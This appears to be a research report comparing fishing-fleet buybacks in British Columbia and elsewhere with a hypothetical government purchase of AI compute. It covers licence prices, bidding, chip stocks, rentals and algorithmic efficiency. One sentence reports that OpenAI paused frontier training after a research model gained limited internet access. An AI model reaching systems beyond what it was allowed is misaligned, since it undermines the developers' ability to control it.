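Many improvements did not depend on buybacks. Other industries and governments developed satellite navigation, images of ocean temperature and better communications before fishers took them up. New gear can also spread quickly once a few boats have shown that it works. In 1995 a small number of Japanese boats fishing for southern bluefin tuna were trying main lines made of a single nylon strand, and Hoyle reports that the whole fleet soon adopted them. A buyback might let some owners afford such equipment a year or two earlier, but most would probably have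 bought it eventually.

There is some direct evidence that buyback money pays for better equipment. Denmark made owners reinvest their scrapping aid, and some New England sellers told GAO they had spent their payments on gear. But nobody established what these owners would have bought without the money. The owner in the British propeller nozzle case received a grant to modernise the boat, not a payment for giving up capacity, so that case doesn't show how buyback money is spent.

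Higher profits could have a wider effect because they go to every owner who stays. Hoyle notes that valuable catches give purse seine companies both a reason to improve their boats and the money to do it. Bastardie and colleagues expect more efficient European boats to earn more, which can help pay for modernisation. Both points fit Weninger and McConnell's prediction that remaining owners will reinvest their gains, but neither is about profits from a buyback. The Northern Prawn records also show no sign of faster growth, but they end only a year after the national buyback.

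A buyback could also raise catch rates without anyone buying equipment. Fish can learn to avoid hooks, and the boldest fish tend to be caught first, so the fish left in a heavily fished stock are harder to catch. Hoyle suggests that this effect may partly reverse when fishing declines. The remaining boats would then catch a larger share of the stock with each hook, which would offset some of the buyback. A researcher who looked only at catch rates could mistake this for new investment.

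A better test would follow the same boats before and after a buyback, record the engines, nets and electronics their owners bought, and compare them with boats in a similar fleet that had no buyback. It would need to run for many years because the difference could build slowly. If the buyback raised the annual growth of fishing power by one percentage point, the two fleets would differ by only about 5 per cent after five years. That is less than half of what a GPS receiver and plotter added to an Australian prawn trawler's fishing power in three years.

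## Bids, licence prices and repeated rounds as signs of anticipation

Clark, Munro and Sumaila's model predicts that fishers act on buybacks they expect, but few researchers have checked whether they do. Measurements of fishing power only show what owners do after a buyback. The best evidence of anticipation is a jump in the price of salmon licences in British Columbia in 2011, though the jump has other possible explanations.

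### Licence prices before an American-funded buyback

Under a treaty on Pacific salmon, the United States gave Canada about $30 million, mainly to shrink Canada's fleet of trollers, which catch salmon on towed lines. Canada set aside C$28.5 million of this to buy licences. Nelson and Blewett (2015) assessed the buyback for the Canadian government in *Review of the Pacific Salmon Treaty Voluntary Salmon Troll Licence Retirement Program*. They had valued troll licences for years, using sales and confidential interviews with people in the industry, so they could track the price before and during the buyback.

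| Year | Estimated value of a troll licence | Range during the year | Licences the buyback retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | C$75,000 | C$70,000–80,000 | 0 |
| 2010 | C$70,000 | C$60,000–75,000 | 0 |
| 2011 | C$110,000 | C$75,000–130,000 | 0 |
| 2012 | C$110,000 | C$85,000–120,000 | 51 |
| 2013 | C$110,000 | C$110,000–150,000 | 47 |
| 2014 | C$120,000 | C$110,000–140,000 | 6 |

People in the industry first mentioned the US grant money in 2010. A year later, Nelson and Blewett recorded that licences had gained value "with the anticipated expenditure of US grant money". Their estimate of licence value had risen by 57 per cent, and most of that year's trading took place before the buyback opened on 23 December 2011.

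The prospect of a smaller, more profitable fleet is a weaker explanation here than in most buybacks, because Canada cut the trollers' allowed catch as it retired their licences.

Nelson and Blewett nevertheless attribute the general rise after 2010 to better prospects for the fishery and a shrinking supply of licences. Later prices give this explanation some support. The estimated value of a licence rose in 2014, even though the government bought only six that year. In 2013 some private buyers had paid as much as C$150,000, while people in the industry put the government's highest price at about C$112,000. Those buyers would have lost money reselling at that price, although some may have hoped that the government would raise its offer, since it still had about C$17 million to spend by Nelson and Blewett's estimate.

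Licence prices had also moved sharply without a buyback. They climbed until 2005, when chinook catches and prices were improving and people speculated that the government would give each boat its own quota, then fell until 2009 and 2010. Most of the expected quotas were never introduced. These earlier swings make it harder to attribute the 2011 rise to the buyback, but they also suggest that licence buyers act on what they expect the government to do.

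Nelson and Blewett also estimated what a licence was worth to someone who fished with it. For an average troller in 2009, at 10 per cent interest, it was worth about C$84,000, close to the market price. This does not rule out that the market price reflected hopes of a buyback, because the estimate assumes that the owner will sell the licence for C$100,000 after ten years. The present value of that sale is about C$39,000, nearly half the total, and the buyer could be another fisher or the government.

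They conclude that there is "no objective way of measuring" how much government purchases inflate licence prices.

### Bidding over thirteen rounds

Officials held 13 rounds of the troll buyback between December 2011 and March 2015. In each round, they set a secret ceiling price, considered the lowest bids first and paid each successful owner the amount bid. Owners whose bids failed could bid again a few months later.

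Under these rules, owners can gain by starting high. Suppose an owner would accept C$90,000 and the secret ceiling is C$110,000. She asks for C$130,000, then C$115,000, then C$105,000. Officials reject the first two bids and accept the third, so she gets C$15,000 more than her minimum. Nelson and Blewett thought owners might well use early bids to "test the waters".

A survey by Nelson and Blewett suggests that some did. They contacted 390 past and present owners, and 63 replied. Of the 30 who had bid, 14 had sold a licence and 24 had seen a bid rejected, so at least eight had experienced both. But some owners held several licences, and the survey did not show whether the rejected bids came first or were higher. The few owners who chose to reply may also differ from the rest of the fleet.

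Testing the ceiling is a milder problem than the one in the models because it doesn't add boats, though it does make each licence more expensive and delay the owner's departure.

It would be more serious if owners held out for a better price, because the buyback might then remove very little. Applications fell from 34 in the eighth round to two in the thirteenth, with more than half the money still unspent. Some owners may have been waiting for officials to raise the price ceiling. Others had better offers from private buyers or wanted to keep fishing, and several said in the survey that the price was far too low for an active fisher.

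Nelson and Blewett suggested raising the ceiling to revive the scheme. An owner who heard about this would have had good reason to wait for the next round. The buyback of Taiwanese-owned tuna longliners instead cut the price in stages so that owners gained by selling early. Nelson and Blewett also reported that people in the industry preferred a short, intense buyback to one that dragged on for years.

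### Salmon buybacks since 1970

Grafton and Nelson, in *The Effects of Buy-Back Programs in the British Columbia Salmon Fishery*, count five buybacks in about three decades: 1970, 1981, 1993, 1996 and 1998–2000. The 1998–2000 buyback was one of the largest anywhere. The troll buyback and another large scheme came later. The table covers the 1970 buyback and those since 1996.

| Buyback | Licences retired | Cost |
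|---|---|---|
| 1970 | About 350 of 5,870 | Just under C$6 million |
| 1996 | About 800 of 4,416 | C$80 million |
| 1998–2000 | About 1,400 | C$198 million |
| 2011–15, trollers only | 104 | About C$11 million |
| 2022–26 | 576 of about 1,340 | Part of a C$123 million budget |

The costs of the first three come from *Salmon buyback may spell sunset on way of life*, a sceptical article about buybacks by the journalist Tom Davis. He reports that the number of licences halved between 1996 and 2000, which implies the figure of about 800 for 1996.

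Much of the catching power removed by the buybacks returned. According to Hakai Magazine, the licensing plan behind the 1970 buyback led to a smaller fleet with more capital, and by one estimate the salmon fleet's capacity grew by half within a decade. Davis cites a 2015 case study that found the fleet's catching power kept increasing after the later buybacks too.

By 1996, an owner who had fished since the 1960s had seen three buybacks and had good reason to expect another. But that doesn't mean he bought a bigger engine or delayed retirement because he expected one. The race for fish would have encouraged him to upgrade anyway.

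Another, simpler explanation for the repeated buybacks is that the salmon business kept getting worse. Salmon runs declined and farmed salmon pushed prices down. Salmon made up 50 to 70 per cent of the value of British Columbia's commercial catch in the 1980s, but 15 per cent by 2004. A fleet that was the right size in 1985 would have been much too large 20 years later, even if no owner had ever thought about a buyback.

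The cost per licence rose from about C$100,000 in 1996 to about C$141,000 in 1998–2000, although fishing was getting worse. This fits the OECD's argument that continuous funding raises licence prices and makes each later buyback more expensive. But an auction accepts the lowest bids first, so the remaining owners will usually ask for more even if they expect no further round. The mix of boats may also have changed, and licences for large net boats and trollers sell for different prices.

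After the 1998–2000 buyback, licence prices roughly tripled for trollers and gillnetters (boats that catch fish in hanging nets), even though salmon prices and catches had fallen far. Owners may have expected another buyback, but each remaining licence also gave access to a larger share of the catch.

### The 2022–26 buyback

Owners had 18 months' warning of the latest buyback, which the fisheries minister announced in June 2021 (Government of Canada, *Minister Jordan announces long-term commercial closures and Licence Retirement Program in effort*, 2021). The government promised to pay market value when it launched the programme (Government of Canada, 2022). iNFOnews' *Ottawa aims to reduce size of salmon fishing industry by buying licences* reported that officials expected to hold several rounds until 2026. Owners therefore knew from the start that they could probably turn down one round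 and bid in the next.

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Pacific Salmon Commercial Licence Retirement Program* reports a final total of 576 retired licences, about 43 per cent of those in British Columbia and Yukon. The Government of Canada's *Pacific Salmon Strategy Initiative* (2026) gives 538, or 40.6 per cent. Owners disposed of only 31 boats through a related scheme, so most of the reduction was in salmon licences rather than boats.

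Fishers complained that the buyback would lower licence prices. The National Observer reported that their union thought the government had designed it to do this and would pick off "the most desperate people". The Campbell River Mirror's *Commercial licence retirement program won't come close to compensating fishers' investment* reported that the union objected partly because owners of active and idle licences bid in the same auction. Someone who had not fished for years could undercut a working fisher who was relying on the sale to fund her retirement.

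The union had an interest in higher payments, but its argument is reasonable. The government had closed nearly 60 per cent of the commercial salmon fisheries for the 2021 season, so many owners had little to fish for and few other buyers. An owner in that position might not hold out, even if they expected several rounds.

The 2022–26 buyback is now closed, but some owners may expect another. Phil Young, an executive at the Canadian Fishing Company, told Davis that the fleet needed to shrink by 80 per cent for the remaining fishers to survive financially. If he is right, the fleet would still have to lose about two-thirds of the licences left after the buyback.

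### Licence holders' views in 2026

A Canadian Senate committee held hearings in 2026 on who should be allowed to own fishing licences on the Pacific coast. The hearings covered every fishery there, including halibut and prawns, and buybacks came up only briefly.

In April, a senator asked whether the government would have to buy licences back from companies if it reserved them for working fishers. Sonia Strobel, who runs a business that sells fish for more than 40 fishing families, preferred a deadline. The Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans' *Evidence* (2026) records her saying that a similar change on the Atlantic coast had given owners seven years to comply, long enough to recover their money. Russell Cameron, a 65-year-old halibut fisherman who hoped to leave fishing within five years, accepted that licence prices would have to fall.

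At the June hearing of the Standing Senate Committee on Fisheries and Oceans, Guy Johnston, a fisherman and union official who owns his licences, also supported a seven-year transition. He said his security came from what he had earned by fishing, so he did not expect a huge profit when he sold.

None of these three witnesses asked for another buyback round. That is weak evidence about licence holders in general, because all three were campaigning to get licences out of investors' hands, and large public payments to investors would have undermined their case. A company that owned dozens of licences might well see a buyback differently.

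The witnesses also attributed high licence prices to the rent owners can charge. Johnston said a British Columbia prawn licence was worth C$1 million and could earn its owner C$100,000 a season in rent, while one in southeast Alaska, where owners must fish their own licences, cost $60,000. Rent of 10 per cent a year would justify the Canadian price without any prospect of a buyback. But the rent is uncertain. Cameron said it had fallen to around C$40,000 in 2026, after a season in which hardly any prawn fishers made money.

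### French payments above second-hand prices

In France, scrapping payments were generally higher than second-hand boat prices, according to *Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks*. The gap was widest in 1991, and the government later brought the payments into line with market prices.

An owner whose boat would sell for €80,000 has little reason to sell now if the government might soon pay €100,000 to scrap it. But such a gap also suggests that few people anticipated the payments. If many had, they would have bought second-hand boats to scrap and pushed the price up towards €100,000. The rules may have stopped new owners from claiming the money, though, in which case the gap is weak evidence of what people expected.

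Tying payments to second-hand prices removes the obvious overpayment. But if buyers expect a scheme, the market price already includes part of the future payment, and the government pays that higher price.

### Norwegian owners and expert interviews

If the anecdote about Norwegian owners dropping their own buyback plan is true, they acted in anticipation of a government buyback by declining to pay for one themselves. In the models, owners instead respond to an expected buyback by building boats to sell to the government.

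The plan was only preliminary and might have failed anyway, because each owner would gain from a smaller fleet whether or not he contributed and so had a reason to let the others pay. Minutes of the owners' meetings, or letters between them and the government, could show whether they had agreed on terms before they heard about the public money.

Norway then ran a series of publicly funded buybacks from 1979. Profits in the purse seine fleet, which catches herring and mackerel, did not clearly rise until the mid-1990s, after the buybacks of those boats had ended. Some of the money may have gone back into the fleet. Smaller catches alone don't explain the delay, because the catch rose in value even as its tonnage fell until the early 1990s.

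In the telephone interviews of 2007–08, researchers spoke to nine experts about four buybacks: the Norwegian case, the Pacific groundfish buyback, Australia's south-east trawl buyback and the 1998–2000 salmon buyback in British Columbia. One interviewee took the Norwegian case as a lesson that governments should stay out of buybacks when the industry is willing to pay. An economist argued that publicly funded buybacks should happen only once.

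These opinions add little to the evidence on anticipation. The nine experts were managers, academics and consultants, not boat owners describing their own decisions, and there were only about two for each fishery. The researchers asked about capacity, economic value, social effects and the state of fish stocks, but did not measure what owners had expected or when they had invested. Some of the experts probably already knew the economic theory, so their agreement with it isn't independent confirmation.

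### Why owners keep idle licences

Economists have suggested that an expected buyback encourages fishers to keep permits they don't use. Records from the British Columbia troll fishery seem consistent with this. The number of tradable licences fell by 150 between 2009 and 2015, and government programmes acquired about 160 over roughly the same period, so it appears that almost nobody gave up a licence without being paid.

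But an owner who wanted to leave could have sold to another fisher for at least C$60,000, so she had no reason to let her licence lapse even if the government never bought another licence.

*Lessons from Fisheries Buybacks* also points out that people with idle licences may be keeping them for the option to fish later. Suppose salmon are worth catching only one year in five, and a licence then earns its owner C$30,000 after costs. That averages C$6,000 a year, which at 10 per cent interest makes the licence worth about C$60,000, even though it is unused four years in five. In permit records, this owner would look the same as one waiting for a buyback.

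### Data that could settle the question

Investment records from before and after a credible announcement would be the most useful evidence. British Columbia's latest buyback launched 18 months after it was announced, which allows a possible test. If owners anticipated the payments, they should have renewed more idle licences and put off more private sales than similar owners who could not take part, such as holders of salmon permits in Alaska. Spending on boats matters less here because the government was buying only licences.

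The test would still be difficult, because the minister announced the fishery closures at the same time. The closures would have lowered licence prices while hopes of a buyback raised them, so prices could have stayed flat even if those hopes had a strong effect. Researchers could partly separate the two effects by comparing licences for fisheries that closed with those for fisheries that stayed open, since owners of both could bid. To test the effect on boat investment, they would need a scheme that paid for boats and had no control date like the Pacific coast's, because a control date discourages some of that investment.

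A second test is what owners do with idle licences after the buyback ends. Those who kept them only for the payment are likely to start selling them or letting them lapse, unless they expect another round, while those who were waiting for better fishing are likely to keep them.

The government's bid records could show whether owners held out. If owners lowered their bids from one round to the next, they were probably testing the ceiling. If they bid only when officials were about to raise it, they were probably waiting for more money. Officials would not show even Nelson and Blewett the ceiling prices from the troll buyback, because they feared disclosure would influence later bids. That reason would no longer apply once a scheme had closed for good.

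## What a paid cut in AI compute would buy, and what would remain outside it

Canadian officials knew how many salmon licences existed before they offered to buy them, but officials buying back AI compute would have no licences to count and would have to rely on outside estimates of how many chips there are and who uses them. As of early December 2026, no government appears to have proposed paying owners to retire AI chips, and nobody appears to have offered AI companies money to pause training. A compute buyback is still hypothetical, but figures on chips sold, installed and rented already show where it could leak.

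### Limits proposed so far

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make governments find and list their clusters of AI chips within 120 days and move them to declared sites that inspectors can visit. Governments would give at least 14 days' notice before transferring chips, and could not destroy any without oversight. They could buy the chips to meet these duties, but the treaty would not require it, and they could instead order the owners to move them. The chips could keep running as long as nobody used them for prohibited training, so the treaty is more like making a fleet use a few inspected harbours than like scrapping boats.

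*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that fail to follow an international agency's safeguards. These export controls would affect where new chips go, but the agreement would not buy or retire old ones.

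AI companies have also slowed some of their own work without payment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls for laws that would limit how fast AI systems can improve their successors. He considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed some of its training. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the company put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

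OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards the company now uses.

Neither company gave up any chips. Their pauses are like closed seasons in a fishery, when the boats stay in port or fish for something else and are ready to return on opening day. A buyback would aim to make the chips themselves unavailable.

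### Choosing a unit

A government could pay for chips, for data-centre power, for hours of chip use, or for the right to run large training jobs. Each has a rough counterpart in fishing.

| What the government buys | Fishing counterpart | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, which it then destroys | Boats | New chips and chips awaiting installation |
| Data-centre power | Engine power | Chips that do more work per watt |
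| Chip-hours | Days at sea | Hours when the chips would have been idle |
| The right to run large training jobs | A licence for one fishery | Smaller jobs, and developers who enter later |

Counting chips would be a poor way to measure a cut in compute, because new models are much more powerful than old ones. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their combined computing power doubled, so the average chip shipped was about a fifth more powerful than in the previous quarter.

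The H100-equivalent corrects for this by comparing each chip with Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number for an H100. Google's TPUv7 is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s by this measure. The figures come from specification sheets, and real performance also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data.

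Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent could therefore do about 77 per cent more of this work than a year earlier, and a count of H100-equivalents would miss that gain. Northern Prawn managers had a similar problem when they counted engine power and owners fitted longer nets, although fishing power never grew nearly this fast.

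Power is easier to check, since electricity companies already meter it. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the worldwide draw of AI compute at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. But an owner who sold a fifth of a site's power could regain all the lost compute by installing chips that do 25 per cent more per watt. The owner could also cut the electricity used by servers, networks and cooling, which typically brings a data centre's draw to about twice the rated power of its chips. If a 100-megawatt site cut these overheads from 50 megawatts to 40, it could run 20 per cent more chips on the same supply.

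Paying for chip-hours would suit a temporary cut, because the owner could switch the chips back on when the payments ended. But owners would sell their least useful hours first. A chip that is idle a quarter of the time could give up a fifth of its hours without doing any less work. New England's fishing days had the same weakness, because the fleet used only about a fifth of the days its permits allowed.

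The right to run large training jobs is closest to what advocates of a slowdown worry about. But the number of such rights isn't fixed, so if a government paid today's five largest developers not to train bigger models, a sixth could buy or rent chips and start. The government would first have to require a licence for large jobs and stop issuing new licences, as limited-entry fisheries do. It would also have to set a size threshold for large jobs, and developers would have an incentive to stay just below it.

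None of these units works well alone. Buying chips together with the electricity connection that served them would come closest to buying a boat together with its licence, because the owner could not just put new chips in the empty racks. The purchase would still leave capacity at other sites untouched. It would also depend on honest records, and some owners might hide chips from the register.

### Chips waiting for power

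By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 4 to 8 million H100s, or 20 to 40 per cent of the total, was not yet in use, depending on how long owners took to install the chips. A government could therefore have bought a fifth of the world's AI computing power by buying only idle chips, without reducing the amount in use.

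These uninstalled chips differ from a fishing permit unused for years, because their owners had paid a great deal for them and mostly planned to run them soon. CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. Buying an uninstalled chip would usually prevent some real use, but only from the date it would have started running.

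Some chips sit unused for longer because data centres lack the space or power for them. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quotes Microsoft's finance chief, who said in October 2025 that the company had been "short the space or the power" in recent years, and not really short of chips. Amazon's chief executive also thought power might be the bottleneck, and that chips could become one later.

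A shortage of power would weaken a buyback of working chips. An owner might have 100,000 identical chips but only enough electricity to run 75,000. If the government bought and destroyed 20,000 of the running chips, the owner could replace them with 20,000 of the 25,000 idle ones, and the site would do as much work as before. If the idle chips were newer, it would do more. The purchase would cut the number of chips by a fifth, but it would limit computing only once the owner had power for more than the remaining 80,000.

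### Rented chips

The companies that train the leading models mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Financial investors may also own the chips. *Amazon to offload $8B worth of AI chips, lease them back* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Amazon planned to sell chips and rent them back.

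A buyback would pay the owner of the compute, but the developer who lost the compute could look for more elsewhere, and Epoch AI's figures suggest there is plenty.

| Capacity | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by the end of 2025 | About 20 |
| Chips running at the end of 2025 | 12–16 |
| Used by OpenAI | 1.7 |
| Used by Google DeepMind | 1.6 |
| Used by Anthropic | 1.2 |
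| Used by Meta's AI laboratory | 1.0 |
| Used by Elon Musk's xAI | 0.6 |

The five developers together used about 6 million, probably less than half of what was running. The rest ran advertising and recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and many other kinds of work. These figures are middle estimates with wide margins, and Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million.

Capacity can move between developers quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That was equal to a quarter of all the compute Anthropic had been using a few months earlier. If a government had just bought a quarter of Anthropic's rented chips from their owners, one such deal would have made up the loss. The buyback would still have reduced the world's total number of chips, but it would have failed if its aim was to slow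 Anthropic, much as scrapping a boat does little to limit an owner who can charter another.

Some developers have rented more computing capacity than they need. *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that AI companies were reselling capacity that stood idle between training runs. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) describes Anthropic handing back rented chips and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, cutting the rent on its Nvidia Blackwell chips by nearly 30 per cent. The resale report relies on a few brokers, and rents had risen by about 30 per cent earlier in the year, so it is too soon to conclude that there is a lasting surplus. But a buyback held during a slump would attract this idle capacity first. The capacity would be cheap to buy, but much of the money would pay to prevent computing that nobody was about to do.

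### Switching from users to training

Developers use much of their compute for inference, which means answering users' requests. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, which includes training. Research took the larger share in 2024, so the division already changes from year to year.

Suppose a developer has 50 units of compute for research and 50 for serving users. If it sold 20 research units to the government and moved 20 units over from serving users, its research would continue as before, while its capacity for users would fall by 40 per cent. Few companies would do this for long, because users bring in the revenue. But a developer that thought it was close to an important advance might accept the lost revenue for a few months. It could also rent extra capacity for its users, whose requests don't need the largest clusters.

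Other companies could make a similar switch. Outside estimates for mid-2025 suggest that about half of Meta's AI chips were used to select advertisements and posts for its social networks. Those chips resemble the New England boats that were already catching other fish and could turn to groundfish when it paid. Some chips are more suitable than others, because large training jobs need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. Recording these connections as well as the number of chips would make it easier to tell which owners could switch.

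### How soon new chips would replace a fifth of the stock

New production is a much bigger gap than idle or rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose a stock of 100 units is growing at that rate, and a government buys and destroys 20 of them while chip makers carry on as planned.

| Time after the purchase | Stock without a purchase | Stock with it | Shortfall |
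|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| 10 weeks | 120 | 100 | 17% |
| 1 year | 260 | 240 | 8% |
| 2 years | 676 | 656 | 3% |

The stock is back at its old level in ten weeks (log 1.2 ÷ log 2.6 = 0.19 of a year). Slower growth would not help much. If the stock grew by only 50 per cent a year, new chips would replace the ones bought in about five and a half months.

The last column matters more for judging the scheme, because the stock would have grown without the purchase too. Compute differs from fishing, where better technology raises the power of every boat and leaves the percentage cut unchanged. Growth in compute comes mainly from additional chips, which a one-off purchase does not affect. The stock stays 20 units smaller than it would have been, but those units become a smaller and smaller share of the total. After a year, the purchase has set the world's capacity back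 by about a month, and after two years by less than a fortnight.

To keep capacity a fifth below its expected path, the government would have to buy 20 units at the start, 32 more during the first year and 83 more during the second.

Chip companies had sold about 16 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times over the next year, it would reach about 42 million, and buying a fifth of them would mean buying a little over 8 million. Broadcom shipped 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, so it alone could replace the whole purchase in about a year without increasing its output. All these estimates are uncertain, and Epoch AI's margins for individual chips often span a factor of two.

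Growth in AI compute might slow. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold and sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these could be due to chance or to a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

This replacement is leakage only if sellers spend their payments on new chips and the makers produce more as a result. The makers may be unable to produce more in the short run. Voltgrid News' *TSMC Hits 75% of Pure-Play Foundry Revenue in Q3* (2026) reports that demand for the most advanced manufacturing still exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026. While factories are full, a seller who orders replacements takes them from another customer and pushes up the price, but the world's total barely changes.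 Over several years, higher prices would help pay for more factories, so the buyback would cause some of the growth that reversed its cut.

### Few makers and short lives

Chip production is also where governments would have an advantage over fisheries managers, because a limit on output would need to cover only a few companies. Shipyards in many countries can build a fishing boat, and owners can buy one second-hand. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design the chips that provide most of the world's AI compute. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, took 75 per cent of the revenue of firms that only make chips designed by other companies. That figure covers all kinds of chips, so TSMC's share of AI chips may differ.

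In the worked example, cutting the first year's production by an eighth would have the same effect by the end of that year as buying a fifth of the existing stock. A limit on output could also continue in later years without new purchases. It would do what a ban on new boats does for a fishing buyback, and without it, buying existing chips would achieve very little. Chip makers would presumably want compensation or fight the limit, but a government would have to deal with only a handful of companies rather than every data centre owner.

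Several governments would still have to agree to a limit. The United States has received 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022, according to Epoch AI, so an American scheme could reach most of the existing chips. China has about 10 per cent, including chips it makes itself. Its domestic production is still well behind, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site. But if other countries limited their output, Chinese makers would have more reason to expand, as other fleets expanded when Italy withdrew its swordfish boats.

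Chips also wear out or become obsolete much faster than boats, which can fish for decades. Epoch AI assumes AI chips last several years, but notes that the exact figure is disputed. This limits what a buyback can achieve, because the destroyed chips would have gone out of use before long anyway. A firm limit on new chips would also eventually shrink the stock without any buyback.

The stock would shrink slowly at first because, at recent growth rates, about 85 per cent of it is less than two years old. If all production stopped and every chip lasted five years, most of today's capacity would remain after three years, and nearly all of the decline would come in the next two. A purchase could be more useful here than in the worked example, since it would cut capacity before a production limit had much effect.

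An auction would need to account for the age of the chips. Suppose two chips are equally powerful, but one has a year of useful life left and is offered at $3,000, while the other has four years left and is offered at $8,000. The older chip is the lower bid, but it costs $3,000 for each year of computing removed, compared with $2,000 for the newer one. Officials who ranked bids only by computing power would buy many chips near retirement, just as payments by tonnage tended to attract worn-out boats.

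### Demand without a catch limit

Demand for compute makes a lasting cut harder. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Some compute rents have fallen recently, which points the other way, but the fall may reflect contracts that particular companies misjudged. If demand keeps growing, every chip the government removes will make the others more valuable, and their owners will look for ways to run them harder.

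In many fisheries a catch limit contains this response, as it did on the Pacific coast. No government or treaty limits total AI training or use, so owners who kept their chips could run more computing, up to the capacity of their hardware, and new owners could join them.

Without a limit on total computing, a buyback would itself have to reduce the amount of computing. Removing working AI chips would do that for as long as nothing replaced them, so leakage would be more serious than in a fishery with a binding catch limit, where it mostly wastes money.

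Weninger and McConnell's explanation for why the remaining owners reinvest depends on a race for a fixed catch, so it is less clear that it applies to AI compute. AI companies compete for customers too, but the total amount of work can grow, and a new data centre may pay for itself without taking business from anyone. Owners would probably keep investing with or without a buyback. Less of the growth would then count as leakage in the strict sense, but the cut wouldn't last any longer.

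A limit on chip production would be the closest available substitute for a catch limit. It would control how much hardware owners could add, but better software could still get more work from each chip, and companies that expected the limit could buy chips before it took effect.

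## Efficiency gains and advance buying in AI compute

If a new training method lets a developer reach the same test score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Algorithmic efficiency is AI's closest equivalent to fishing power, and it grows much faster.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They compared how well more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text, allowing for model size and the amount of training data. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

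Newer estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their margins of error. Anson Ho, one of that study's lead authors, collected them in February 2026 for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was tenfold, and he gave an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 50. He also admitted that one of his papers had assumed all companies had equally good software at any given time. A critic, Parker Whitfill, had calculated that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

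*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives one of the highest figures. It looks at models that matched an existing level of performance using less compute than any earlier model, so its figure includes the advantage of following others. As Epoch AI points out, companies behind the leaders can learn from them what works and skip many expensive experiments. A leading developer that lost half its chips would have nobody to copy, so the sixtyfold rate is much too high for judging how soon it could recover.

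Trained models are also getting cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone, apart from cheaper hardware and price competition, cut the cost about threefold a year. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined an estimate of this kind with three estimates for training and got 2.5-fold a year, with a range from about 1.5 to 7.5.

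### Whether the gains depend on scale

Most of these rates come from years when developers' compute use was growing rapidly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If efficiency gains depended on that growth, they would slow after a buyback.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with old and new methods to compare how much compute they needed. They compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the transformer, which most of today's language models use. The transformer needed about an eighth as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models typically used in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold saving. The other changes they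 tested mostly saved the same proportion at every size, and together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

They estimate overall progress at 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of it came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of what looked like steady invention would then be two inventions whose benefits increased as models grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes this as good evidence that such methods matter a great deal. But the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation.

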